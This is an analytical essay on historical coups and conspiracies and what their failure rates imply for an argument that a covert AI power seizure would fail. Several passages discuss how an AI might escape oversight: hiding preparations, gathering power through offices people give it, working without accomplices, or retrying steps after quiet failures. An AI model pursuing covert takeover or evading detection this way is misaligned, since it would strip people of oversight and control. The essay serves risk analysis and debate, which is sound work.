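# Failed coups and conspiracies as evidence on the fragility of secret multi-step plans

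## Secret plans with many steps, and the argument drawn from their failures

A conspiracy is a secret agreement among several people to do something that others would stop if they knew about it. The best-documented ones are political plots to kill a ruler, overthrow a government or seize a city. Historians have recorded a great many, and plenty failed because of something small, such as a guest missing a dinner or a conspirator talking to a friend. In recent years, people debating artificial intelligence have also drawn on this record. Some writers fear that an advanced AI system might take control from people after preparing in secret. Others reply that elaborate plans tend to fail in practice, however clever the planner, and cite evidence from war and politics.

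Giulio Belanti's attempt on the life of Pandolfo Petrucci, the ruler of Siena, failed by accident. Belanti hated Petrucci, who had given him his daughter as a wife and then taken her away again. Petrucci passed Belanti's house almost every day on his way to visit a sick kinsman, so Belanti hid armed men inside the doorway and put a lookout at a window. The lookout gave the signal, but Petrucci then met a friend a little way short of the house and stopped to talk. Some of his companions walked on ahead, saw and heard the weapons, and discovered the ambush. Belanti and his men had to flee the city. Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and political writer, told the story in *Of Conspiracies*, a chapter of his *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, and thought that "no provision can be made" against accidents of this sort.

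### What the words mean

A secret multi-step plan requires several actions to succeed in sequence while the people who could stop it do not know its purpose. When two or more people share such a plan, it is a conspiracy.

"Coup" is a narrower term. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but judging success by whether the plotters got what they wanted would mean relying on their stated aims, which are nearly always democracy and freedom.

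A coup conspiracy is a planned coup that others stopped before its launch. Powell and Thyne exclude conspiracies from their data because large news outlets often miss them and governments invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression. The University of Illinois's Cline Center counts 281 of them between 1945 and early 2026 in its *Coup d'État Project*, separately from coups that reached open action, about half of which succeeded. Here, "launched plot" means any plot that reached open action, whatever its outcome.

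Arguments about secrecy often confuse exposure with failure. A plot is exposed when the people it was hidden from learn of it, and it fails when the plotters do not achieve its purpose. Machiavelli describes plots that failed before exposure or without it, and one that succeeded after it. Some men who had sworn to kill Sitalces, king of Thrace, met him at the chosen place on the chosen day, and nobody raised a hand. They went home blaming one another, and did the same more than once before word got out. Caesar's killers kept their secret until they killed him, but the Roman people then drove them out, and every one of them died violently. The Duke of Athens, who had made himself tyrant of Florence, discovered a plot against him and arrested one of the plotters. The rest then took up arms and deposed him, so exposure made the plot succeed sooner.

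### Machiavelli on conspiracies

Machiavelli's *Of Conspiracies* is still one of the fullest treatments of why plots fail. He observes that few people have the power to make open war on a prince, while anyone can conspire against him, yet few of the many conspiracies succeed. He argues that this is because plotters are in danger while they plan, while they carry out the plot, and afterward, and hardly anyone gets through all three stages.

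Machiavelli thinks a conspiracy faces its gravest dangers before it is carried out, mainly from informers. A plotter can recruit people devoted enough to die for him, but he will find one or two of those at most. He can also recruit people who hate the prince, but by letting such a malcontent into the secret "you have supplied him with the means whereby he may become contented", since he can now sell it. Loose talk is another danger. A slave overheard the sons of Brutus dealing with the envoys of the exiled king Tarquin. Dymnus, who was in a plot against Alexander the Great, told a youth he loved, who told Cebalinus, who told the king.

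Someone can discover a plot even when no conspirator reveals it. On the day before he was to kill Nero, Scaevinus made his will, freed his slaves, and asked his freedman Milichus to sharpen an old rusty dagger and get bandages ready. Milichus guessed the plan. Nero's men arrested Scaevinus and a fellow conspirator who had spent a long time talking to him in private. The two gave different accounts of the conversation, and under torture they confessed. Machiavelli's rule is that the secret will come out "whenever more than three or four persons are privy to it". He acknowledges exceptions, such as the Pazzi family's plot of 1478 against Lorenzo and Giuliano de' Medici, the brothers who dominated Florence. More than fifty people were in on it, and nobody discovered it until the conspirators struck. He says people regard such cases as miracles.

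Machiavelli returns to the Pazzi conspiracy as his chief example of a plan that failed in execution. The conspirators meant to kill both Medici brothers, Giuliano and Lorenzo, at a banquet. One man was to carry out the murder, another to seize the palace, and a third to ride through the streets calling the people to liberty. While everyone was gathered for High Mass in the cathedral, the conspirators learned that Giuliano would not be coming to the banquet, so they decided to kill the brothers in the church. But Giovambattista of Montesecco refused to commit murder there, so they had to reassign the parts, and the men with new parts had no time to work up their courage. Giuliano was killed, but Lorenzo survived and the conspirators were overpowered. Machiavelli concludes that it is usually better to stick to a plan with known disadvantages than to change it at a moment's notice.

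Conspirators sometimes lose their courage too. Quintianus rushed at the emperor Commodus with a drawn dagger but announced that the senate had sent it, which gave the guards time to seize him. Antonio of Volterra cried "Ah traitor!" as he came up to Lorenzo de' Medici, and Machiavelli thinks the exclamation saved Lorenzo. Guilt can also make conspirators think they have been discovered when they have not. On the morning of Caesar's murder, the conspirators saw one of their own, Pompilius Lenas, talking at length with Caesar. They thought he was betraying them and would have attacked on the spot if Caesar had not come away looking calm. Machiavelli adds that such a panic becomes more likely as more people share the secret.

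After a ruler is killed, his son, his brother or the people may avenge him. The killers of Count Girolamo of Forlì held his wife Caterina and her children prisoner, and let her into the citadel because she promised to have it surrendered. Once inside, she threatened them from the walls and told them that they still held her children, but she could have more. The conspirators ended in perpetual exile.

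Machiavelli thought that plots could succeed, and he recommended giving accomplices no time to inform as the "only safeguard". He gave examples. In Epirus, Nelematus gathered his friends and kinsmen and urged them to free the country from the tyrant Aristotimus. When some asked for time to consider, he had his slaves shut the doors and told them to swear to go at once or he would hand them over as prisoners. They went, and succeeded. Seven Persian nobles overthrew a usurper after one of them, Darius, told the waverers that either they all went now or he would denounce them. When the Etolians sent Alasamenes to Sparta with two hundred foot soldiers and thirty horsemen, supposedly to help the tyrant Nabis, only Alasamenes knew that the mission was to kill Nabis.

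Machiavelli says of plots on this pattern that "they have all succeeded", but a handful of stories cannot support that claim. He took his cases from histories, and an attempt that collapsed at the outset may have left a historian nothing to write about. His own examples also show a drawback of the method. Men who learn their task at the last minute have no time to prepare, and unprepared men ruined the Pazzi plot in the cathedral. Even Alasamenes, in Livy's account, had to collect his confused thoughts when the time came to tell his followers.

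Two further exceptions are the lone assassin and the citizen who wants to rule a republic. A lone assassin runs no risk of betrayal before the act, since nobody else knows of the plan. Pausanias, for example, killed Philip of Macedon amid a thousand armed guards. The citizen can gather power "without betraying his wishes or designs to any", because republics are slow to take alarm. Pandolfo Petrucci, whom Belanti failed to kill, did this in Siena. He returned from exile and received command of the public guard, a routine office that others had turned down. He soon used its armed men to become ruler of the city.

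### Friction and tight coupling

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the broader problem of which Belanti's bad luck is an example. In *On War*, he wrote that everything in war is simple, "but the simplest thing is difficult". He asks the reader to picture a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before night on a good road. The next station has no fresh horses, or only bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and darkness, and he is glad in the end to reach any lodging at all. Friction is the sum of such obstacles, none of them serious alone, and it separates real war from war on paper. An army produces plenty of it because any individual in it can cause a delay, and because it meets chance at every point. Fog keeps a report from reaching the general, or rain turns a three-hour march into one of eight.

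Clausewitz thought friction could be partly overcome. A strong will can force a way through, though it wears down the army, and experienced officers learn what to expect. Machiavelli similarly advises choosing people who have done this sort of thing before. Most plotters cannot follow this advice because few people have taken part in a coup.

Friction explains why small mishaps happen, and the study of industrial accidents helps explain why one can bring down a whole plan. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled. Perrow explains in *Normal Accidents* that in a tightly coupled system, delays are not possible, the steps come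 in a fixed order, only one method will work, and there is little slack in supplies or people. A fault in one part therefore spreads before anyone can correct it. It took four failures to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own.

Plots that depend on surprise tend to be this rigid. Once Belanti's lookout had signalled, the men in the doorway were armed and ready, and the plan made no allowance for a few minutes' conversation in the street. The Pazzi had assigned parts for a single occasion, so when the occasion changed, they had to change everything else in the time it takes to say Mass.

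Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think Perrow is too pessimistic because he treats redundancy (backup parts and safety devices) as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also simplify a system and loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control, they point out, is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Plots also vary in how much room they leave for correcting mistakes, from an ambush, which leaves none, to Petrucci's rise through a minor office, which left a good deal.

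### The fragility argument

A covert AI power seizure, in the sense used from here on, is an event in which an AI system, acting on its own aims, takes control from people while hiding its preparations. The argument that history counts against such an event has four steps:

1. Capable people often fail when they attempt secret plans with many steps.
2. They fail from causes that skill does not remove, such as chance, missing information and dependence on other people.
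3. A covert AI power seizure would be a plan of this kind.
4. So it would probably fail, or people would notice it in time.

Nobody seems to have made the argument in exactly this form, but parts of it have been published. In a 2023 essay for The New Atlantis, *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus applied Clausewitz's idea of friction to the AI mastermind of popular scenarios, which has no body and must bribe, persuade and blackmail people into acting for it. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle and depended on informants, spies and officers who each reported what their superior wanted to hear. Elkus complains that in the doom stories only humans meet with friction, though he grants that his objections do not decisively refute those stories.

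The computer scientists Barak and Edelman take a different approach to premise 2 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that events involving many interacting people are chaotic, and that beyond some time horizon even a far more capable forecaster does no better than someone using simple rules of thumb. Intelligence would then bring diminishing returns in long-range strategy, though not in engineering or hacking. They also expect that a scheming AI would face people with capable AI tools of their own, so it shouldn't be compared with unaided humans.

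Testing premise 1 is mostly a matter of measuring how often coups succeed, how the odds fall as a plan gains steps, and how long groups of a given size have kept a secret. The evidence also includes close-run cases, such as the plot of 20 July 1944 against Hitler and the Moscow coup of 1991, and coups that went to plan, such as those in Chile and Portugal. The figures leave out plotters who gave up early or were never found out, and it is not obvious which way this biases the results.

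Premise 2 depends on why plots failed rather than how often, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. If a plot failed because a bomb did not kill its target or a messenger was late, one can ask whether a better planner would have allowed for it. If it failed because an accomplice lost his nerve, one can ask whether the planner needed accomplices. Terrorist plots, the Watergate cover-up and the covert operations of states are all useful here. Covert operations are especially so because states have money, training and practice, which makes these cases the closest to holding skill constant at a high level.

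The record of human plots offers the least direct evidence on premise 3. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 1973 and with a covert human conspiracy that gives few detectable signs, a comparison that favours the premise. But secrecy may not be essential to the danger. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, describes systems that carry out their plans either unnoticed or with enough skill and power that noticing them would not help. Machiavelli's lone assassin and patient citizen raise similar doubts. Like the assassin, an AI system might need no human accomplices, or like the citizen, it might gather power through offices that people willingly give it. Each cause of failure in human plots therefore has to be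 examined separately to see whether an AI system would share it.

The words "in time" in the conclusion of step 4 also require the defenders to notice the plan while they are still strong enough to act on what they know. Machiavelli advised rulers who uncovered a plot to compare the conspirators' strength with their own and, if the conspirators were stronger, to hide what they knew until they had the force to crush them. The Duke of Athens noticed the plot in Florence early enough to make an arrest but still lost the city.

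## What the success rate of coups measures

Coups offer the best chance to test the first premise of the fragility argument, that capable people often fail when they attempt secret plans with many steps. Political scientists have been listing coups since at least the late 1960s, and most of their lists put the success rate at about half. That rate could support the premise, because the people behind the failed attempts were mostly officers with troops and inside knowledge. It could also count against the premise, because a one-in-two chance of overthrowing a government sounds rather good. But the rate may mostly reflect how good the odds have to look before plotters will risk their lives, rather than how hard coups are.

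### Counting coups

Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists into 1,259 alleged coups. Two or more lists agreed on the exact date and outcome of 377 of these, and Powell and Thyne could confirm another 73. They discarded the remaining 809, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167, mostly plots and rumours, in which nobody had openly challenged the executive, and 153 that were rebel fighting. Most of the discarded events fit the definitions used in the original lists. A search of news archives for missing cases brought the total to 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

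The success rate of coups varied only modestly between the regions with many coups. It was 51.5% in Africa, 48.3% in the Americas, 45.8% in the Middle East and 55.9% in Asia. Europe had only twelve attempts, four of them successful. The rate has varied more over time. It peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, fell until the turn of the century, and then rose, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeding. The number of attempts has fallen since the mid-1960s.

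In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, Zhu Qi (2024) counted 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, in a version of Powell and Thyne's list that ran to 2023. At the end of August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt made in Niger on the 29th and warned that larger updates would soon bring substantial revisions.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, started from the Powell and Thyne list, dropped 34 events and added 37, and required plotters to hold power for ten days rather than seven. They also compared their totals with those of several other lists, including ones by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* covers 1950 to 2000, by De Bruin, and by Marshall and Marshall of the Center for Systemic Peace. The table compares these totals with those of the Cline Center, whose list is the largest.

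| List | Years | Events counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, original | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, later version | 1950–2023 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 50.5% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 50.6% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 39.6% |
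| Cline Center, launched plots only | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| Cline Center, with known conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |

The agreement around one-half is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the lists are partly built from one another. Albrecht and colleagues began with Powell and Thyne's events, and the Cline Center has drawn on both Powell and Thyne and Marshall and Marshall. The success rate in the Marshall and Marshall list is probably low in part because they count plots that never got going, which lowers the rate without making any actual coup less likely to work. When Powell and Thyne checked an earlier edition of the list, they rejected 124 of its 434 events, about three in ten of them because nobody had made an open move.

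### Plots that never reached the open

In the Cline Center data, 472 of the plots that reached open action succeeded and 408 failed, a success rate of 54%. Counting the 281 known conspiracies as failures lowers the rate to 41%. The first figure is closer to a plotter's chances on the morning of the coup. The second is more relevant to the fragility argument, because a plot that the police break up a week before its date is as much a failed secret plan as one that collapses at the palace gates.

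Neither figure is settled. The Cline Center's definition is wider than Powell and Thyne's because it includes efforts to displace the top authority in any branch of government, not only the executive. Its totals also keep growing as its staff review other people's lists. The Cline Center added 94 events in January 2025, 66 of which Powell and Thyne had discarded, and another 67 in February 2026, 47 of which came from a rival list. The staff also sometimes reclassify cases. For example, they moved the December 2022 events in Brazil from attempted coup to conspiracy.

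Some of the 281 conspiracies may never have existed, since governments sometimes invent plots. Even when a government arrests people, it can be hard to say what it prevented. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can know whether they would have gone through with it. If half of the Cline Center's conspiracies were invented, the success rate for real known plots would be about 46% rather than 41%.

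The bigger gap is the plots that nobody discovered. A group of officers may meet a few times, decide that the armoured brigade will not join them, and drop the subject, and no list will include their plot. If there were as many such plots as known conspiracies, the success rate for all plots would be about 33%. If there were as many as all the events in the Cline Center's data, it would be about 20%. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody can estimate the real rate.

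Leaving out the undiscovered plots makes plotting look more successful than it is, because the people who gave up never got what they wanted. It also makes secrecy look weaker than it is, because these plotters kept their secret completely. Known conspiracies make up 24% of all known plots, and a reader might take this as the chance that a plot comes to light before its launch. The true chance would be lower if many groups had quit undetected.

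The lists also miss some people who did take power. Powell and Thyne discarded 52 cases in which a sitting leader seized extra powers and 45 in which someone removed or tried to remove the executive by legal means, because neither fits their definition of a coup. Someone who rose as Pandolfo Petrucci did, becoming ruler of Siena by way of a minor office, would probably not appear in their data. A record of coups therefore covers fast, open seizures of power and gives little information about slow ones.

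### Insiders and outsiders

Coups differ in their aims. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, introduced Colpus, the rival dataset from which the Cline Center took its 47 events. They separate leader reshuffling coups, which change the leader but keep the ruling coalition, from regime change coups, which significantly alter that coalition. They found that poverty, one of the best-established predictors of coups, predicts only regime change coups. Kim and Sudduth, in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, similarly argue that whether a dictator's parliament or party deters coups depends on who the plotters are and what they want. If the causes of the two kinds differ this much, a single success rate for coups may average over quite different undertakings.

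The success rate of coups varies with the position of the plotters. Albrecht and colleagues divide coup-makers into elite officers and combat officers. Elite officers belong to the political leadership as well as the military: defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the army or air force, and members of a ruling junta. Combat officers are everyone else, mostly from the middle and lower ranks, who have no share in government. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts (about 146 of 191), and combat officers in 29% (about 83 of 286).

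The often-quoted success rate of one-half therefore describes neither group. It averages a group that succeeded three times in four with one that succeeded less than one time in three, so it depends on each group's share of the attempts. Those shares have shifted slightly. Combat officers made 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000 (67%), compared with about 60% over the whole period.

Albrecht and colleagues classify coups by their leaders' political standing rather than their rank, and the two often don't match. They count the Egyptian coup of 1952 as a combat officers' coup because Colonel Nasser led it from outside the government, although a general, Naguib, took part. Nasser was on the ruling junta when he moved against Naguib two years later, so they count that as an elite coup, even though its leader was a colonel. According to De Bruin's data on ranks, 49 of their combat officers' coups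 included a general, and 40 of their elite coups did not.

Singh sorts coup attempts into three levels, mainly by rank. Attempts from the top usually have generals behind them, those from the middle have majors and colonels, and those from the bottom have captains, sergeants and enlisted men. Of the 471 attempts in Singh's data, 274 came from the top and 197 from the middle or bottom. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh found that attempts from the lower levels tended to fail, and attributed this to junior officers' difficulty in convincing the rest of the army that they will win. A newer list in *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) covers 474 coups from 1950 to 2020. Senior officers are the largest group among its leaders, middle and junior ranks make up a substantial share, and civilians led only a few.

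The gap between 76% and 29% may arise because a plan's success depends mostly on what its makers start with. An army chief who wants to remove a president already has authority over the people who would have to stop him. A captain has to win that authority during the coup, which adds steps to the plan. I think this explanation is reasonable, but the gap can also arise because plotters choose when to act.

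### When plotters launch

Nobody assigns coups at random. Plotters can wait, and most people who would like to overthrow a government never try. To see what this does to the success rate, suppose that a group of plotters is deciding whether to go ahead. Let p be their chance of success. Let G be what they gain if they win, and L what they lose if they try and fail, which usually means prison, exile or death. Let S be what they lose if they do nothing, for example because the ruler is about to dismiss them. If they launch, they can expect

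p × G − (1 − p) × L

and if they do nothing they get −S. Launching is worth it when the first is at least as large as the second:

p × G − (1 − p) × L ≥ −S

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (G + L) ≥ L − S, so the plotters should launch when

p ≥ (L − S) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success that they will accept. Three examples show how much it can vary.

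- If winning is worth as much as losing costs, and doing nothing costs nothing (G = 1, L = 1, S = 0), they need a chance of at least 0.5.
- If doing nothing costs half as much as failing (G = 1, L = 1, S = 0.5), the minimum drops to 0.25. Three in four such attempts could fail, and every group of plotters would still have made a sensible choice.
- If failure costs nine times what success would bring (G = 1, L = 9, S = 0), the minimum rises to 0.9. Anyone who listed the attempts of plotters like these would find that nearly all of them succeeded.

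These examples differ only in the plotter's stakes, while the government, its police and the difficulty of keeping secrets stay the same. A plotter with different stakes, whether a frightened general or an AI system, would act at different odds of success, which would produce a different success rate.

The middle example is realistic. Zhu Qi mentions Idi Amin, who overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his command. Doing nothing was dangerous for Amin, as it is for any plotter who suspects that somebody has talked. The longer plotters wait, the more chances an informer has to go to the police, so S may grow as the plot gets older, and a group that would once have held out for good odds may settle for poor ones. If S reaches L, meaning that doing nothing is as bad as failing, the minimum falls to zero and the plotters should try however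 slim their chances.

S is negative when doing nothing is pleasant. Suppose an army chief's comfortable position is worth 0.5 on the same scale, so S is -0.5, and G and L both equal 1. The minimum is then 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. That is close to the 76.4% that Albrecht and colleagues found for elite officers, and the example with S at 0.5 comes close to their 29% for combat officers. So insiders might succeed more often simply because they have more to lose by gambling, and outsiders less often because they are more desperate. But I chose these values of S after seeing the results, and other explanations also fit. Insiders may be better placed to win, or junior officers may be too optimistic about their chances.

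### Does the rate say anything about governments?

*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models coups as launched by choice rather than drawn at random. In the model, a core of plotters moves as soon as its prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore measures the balance of risk and reward at which plotters act, and gives no information about the strength of the governments they attack.

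In two imaginary countries, plotters act only when a coup has an even chance of success. The first has a weak government, and the chance of success rises to one-half ten times in a decade. The second has a strong government, and this happens once. The first country therefore has ten attempts and the second has one, each with an even chance. Across many such countries, about half of the attempts would succeed under both kinds of government. A stronger government has fewer coup attempts, but those it does have are no less likely to succeed. Capozza uses this to explain why the observed success rate is near one-half and has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer.

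The argument holds only if the odds of success change gradually. If they jump, for example because the president suddenly flies abroad, plotters may get a chance far above the minimum they would accept. Suppose that opportunities are equally likely to have any chance of success from 0 to 1, and that plotters take all those above one-half. Then 75% of their coups will succeed, although they would have settled for 50%. The success rate is then only an upper limit on the odds that plotters demand, and the government's strength can affect that rate after all. The argument also holds only if plotters judge their chances correctly on average. Overconfident plotters would succeed less often than the minimum they set.

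If the overall success rate of one-half is an average of 76% for insiders and 29% for outsiders, coup-makers do not accept a single level of risk, as a simple version of this explanation would require. Capozza can allow for that, since different plotters may face different stakes, and notes that the rate is highest for the actors with the least firepower. But nobody has measured the stakes. With S at zero, a success rate of 29% would mean that combat officers valued winning about 2.4 times as much as they feared losing, and 76.4% would mean that elite officers feared losing about 3.2 times as much as they valued winning. This calculation can turn any success rate into a ratio of stakes, so a match between the two is not evidence that the model is right.

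Zhu Qi tried to test the selection argument statistically. Zhu Qi's version of the launch rule leaves out the harm from doing nothing and assumes that the gain from success roughly equals the loss from failure, because neither can really be measured. This gives a minimum success rate of 50%. The historical rate of 49.9% seems to support that figure, but only because of the assumption. It is more telling that the number of attempts varies enormously between kinds of government while success rates stay around one-half. Military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years (one country observed for one year) but more than 22% of coups. Regimes with a dominant party account for 22.6% of country-years and 16.7% of coups. Year for year, a military regime was about five times as likely to face a coup as a dominant-party regime.

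Zhu Qi then fitted two equations, one for whether a coup attempt occurs in a given country and year and one for whether it succeeds. The method allows for causes that researchers cannot see, such as a quiet promise of support from the air force, which might both encourage plotters to act and help them win. If such causes matter, the unexplained parts of the two equations should be positively correlated. Zhu Qi estimated a large correlation, 0.709, but its p-value was 0.445. If the true correlation were zero, an estimate at least that far from zero would still occur nearly half the time.

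Zhu Qi takes this to mean that selection may matter less than expected, but the result is too imprecise to support even that, since it is consistent with both a strong correlation and none. To tell the two equations apart, the method also relies on a factor that affects whether plotters try but not whether they succeed. Zhu Qi used the number of earlier coups in the country, which predicted attempts poorly. Most of the other factors did not predict success, though higher income per person was associated with fewer successes. Zhu Qi takes this to mean that plotters choose their moments well. It could equally mean that coups depend on things no dataset records, or that a few hundred cases are too few to detect the effects.

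In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) tried to separate the wish to overthrow a government from the ability to do it. In their model, people must each decide whether to join a coup without knowing exactly how strong the government is, and the coup works if enough of them join. Someone indifferent between joining and staying out sees a chance of success equal to the loss from a failed coup divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a successful one. This is the launch rule with S at zero, applied to followers instead of leaders. They fitted the model to the Cline Center's data for 1950 to 2021 and found that coups offered less reward in richer countries, in faster-growing ones and under longer-lasting regimes. Their estimates of what makes a government strong were much less precise, because only years with a coup provide information about that.

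Baker and colleagues' model cannot settle the argument with Capozza, because it assumes the answer. Whether a coup takes place in the model depends only on the benefits, so a strong government does not deter plotters, whereas Capozza's plotters watch the odds and wait. Baker and colleagues also treat the Cline Center's conspiracies as small coups that failed. They count 839 country-years with coup activity, 376 of them successful, for a rate of 45%. Without the 198 conspiracies, the rate would be 59%. None of the 198 succeeded, which they present as evidence that participation matters. But the Cline Center classifies events by outcome, as realized coups, attempted coups or conspiracies, so a plot that succeeded would not be listed as a conspiracy.

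One of their findings shows how selection can mislead. Rulers who fear coups often set up rival armed units or reshape the army to make a coup harder, a practice known as coup-proofing. Baker and colleagues found that governments that do this tended to be weaker, though one would expect them to be stronger. They suggest that coup-proofing is a symptom of weakness, adopted by the governments most at risk. The effect was not statistically significant in every version of their analysis.

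To find out how much of the success rate comes from plotters' choices, one would need to know what odds they thought they had when they decided to go ahead, and how often groups with worse odds decided not to. Lists of outcomes include neither. Letters, diaries and trial records from individual plots provide some evidence of the first, and in some of them the conspirators discussed their chances frankly.

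## How the odds fall as steps are added

Conspirators who discuss their chances have to judge a whole chain of events at once. Their recruits must keep quiet, the ruler must turn up where they expect him, and the troops must follow orders. If no step affects any other, the chance that they all work is the product of the separate chances. For a plan of n steps, each with the same chance s of working, that is

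s × s × … × s (n times) = sⁿ

Suppose a plan needs ten independent steps to succeed, and each has a 90% chance. The plan's chance of success is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so it fails nearly two times in three.

A plan that needs every step to work is less likely to succeed than its weakest step, because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together and each one below 100% lowers the result. A plan with nine steps at 90% and one at 60% succeeds 23% of the time. Making the 60% step certain to work would raise this only to 39%.

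| Chance per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The success rate of each step can also be estimated from the overall rate. If a ten-step plan succeeds half the time, each step succeeds about 93% of the time (0.5^(1/10) = 0.933), so half of all coup attempts could fail even if plotters are good at each step. Over ten steps, the elite officers' success rate of 76.4% comes to 97% a step, and the combat officers' 29% comes to 88%. Or perhaps both groups manage 90% a step, and elite officers need two or three steps where combat officers need about twelve. Nobody can tell which, because there is no fixed way to divide a plan into steps, and "seize the capital" could count as one step or twenty.

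### Second tries

If the plotters can try every step twice, and the second try is independent of the first and just as likely to work, both tries at a step fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Each step then works 99% of the time, and the whole ten-step plan works 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, up from 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% with one try per step.

This depends on the two tries failing for different reasons. Plotters can replace a messenger who falls ill, but a second messenger will do no better with a general who has already decided to stay loyal. Suppose that half of each step's 10% failure chance comes from causes like the loyal general, which defeat both tries, and half from one-off bad luck:

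- The shared cause defeats both tries: 5%.
- Bad luck strikes both tries: about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.
- The step fails: 5% + 0.25% = 5.25%, so it works 94.75% of the time.
- The whole plan works: 0.9475¹⁰ = 0.58.

The second try still raises the odds from 35% to 58%, but more than half of its benefit is lost. More tries would add very little, because even with unlimited tries each step would fail 5% of the time, and the plan would work 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time.

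Engineers make the same calculation for backup equipment. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes the simplest version, in which every component in a group fails when the common cause occurs. The NRC, the US nuclear safety regulator, looks for such groups among components that share a manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A conspiracy's second attempt often resembles its first more closely than two backup pumps resemble each other, because the same few people make it against the same target.

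### Quiet failures and points of no return

A failed attempt can also alert its targets. The men who had sworn to kill Sitalces could meet him again because none of them attacked, so their plot went unnoticed. Belanti had to leave Siena after his ambush was discovered.

Suppose each try at a step works 90% of the time, fails quietly 5% of the time, and fails noisily 5% of the time. A noisy failure ends the plot. If the plotters can retry after quiet failures as often as they like, the step works in 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05) = 94.7% of cases. A plan with ten such steps then succeeds 58% of the time. That figure would fall back to 35% if every failure were noisy and rise to 100% if every failure were quiet.

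When plotters can retry a step until it either succeeds or fails noisily, the ratio of successes to noisy failures matters more than the success rate of a single try. If each try succeeds 10% of the time and fails noisily 1% of the time, the chance of eventual success is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%, slightly better than a single try at 90%. This calculation leaves out the risk that somebody may talk while the plotters wait for another chance. That risk limits people more than it might limit an AI system that could repeat some steps very quickly.

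Many plans allow steps to be retried only up to a certain point. The plotters of July 1944 called off earlier attempts on Hitler without being caught, but they couldn't call off the last one after the bomb exploded. The odds depend heavily on how many steps come before that point. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each try at a step has an independent 90% chance of success. If the plotters can try the first eight steps twice, the plan works 0.99⁸ × 0.9² = 75% of the time. If they can try only the first two steps twice, it works 0.99² × 0.9⁸ = 42% of the time.

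Plotters who can pause can also see how the early steps turned out before they launch. Those who give up at that point aren't counted, so the success rate of launched coups mostly reflects the steps after the launch. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and four of them follow the launch, 66% of launched plans will succeed, but only 35% of all plans begun will.

### When one factor decides every step

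All of these calculations treat the steps as independent. In a coup they rarely are, because many of them depend on the army's loyalty, which the plotters can only guess. If the soldiers are tired of the government, the palace guard gives way and distant garrisons stay in barracks, but if they are loyal, the plotters meet resistance everywhere.

Suppose that the army is disaffected half the time, and that each step then works 99% of the time. The other half of the time it is loyal, and each step works 81% of the time. On average each step still works 90% of the time, but the plan as a whole works

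½ × 0.99¹⁰ + ½ × 0.81¹⁰ = ½ × 0.904 + ½ × 0.122 = 0.51

The odds have risen from 35% to 51%, though the steps are no more reliable on average. In the extreme case, the army's mood alone determines whether all the steps work or all of them fail, and the plan works 90% of the time.

Improving the odds of one step can also worsen the odds of another. Recruiting more men, for example, makes a palace easier to seize but the plot harder to keep secret. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time and the failures never overlap, every attempt fails at exactly one step and the plan never works. From the 90% figure alone, we can therefore conclude only that the plan's chance of success is between 0 and 90%.

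When the steps of a plan share a cause, they tend to succeed together, which raises the odds of completing them all. A shared cause also makes a retry less useful, because the second try tends to fail along with the first.

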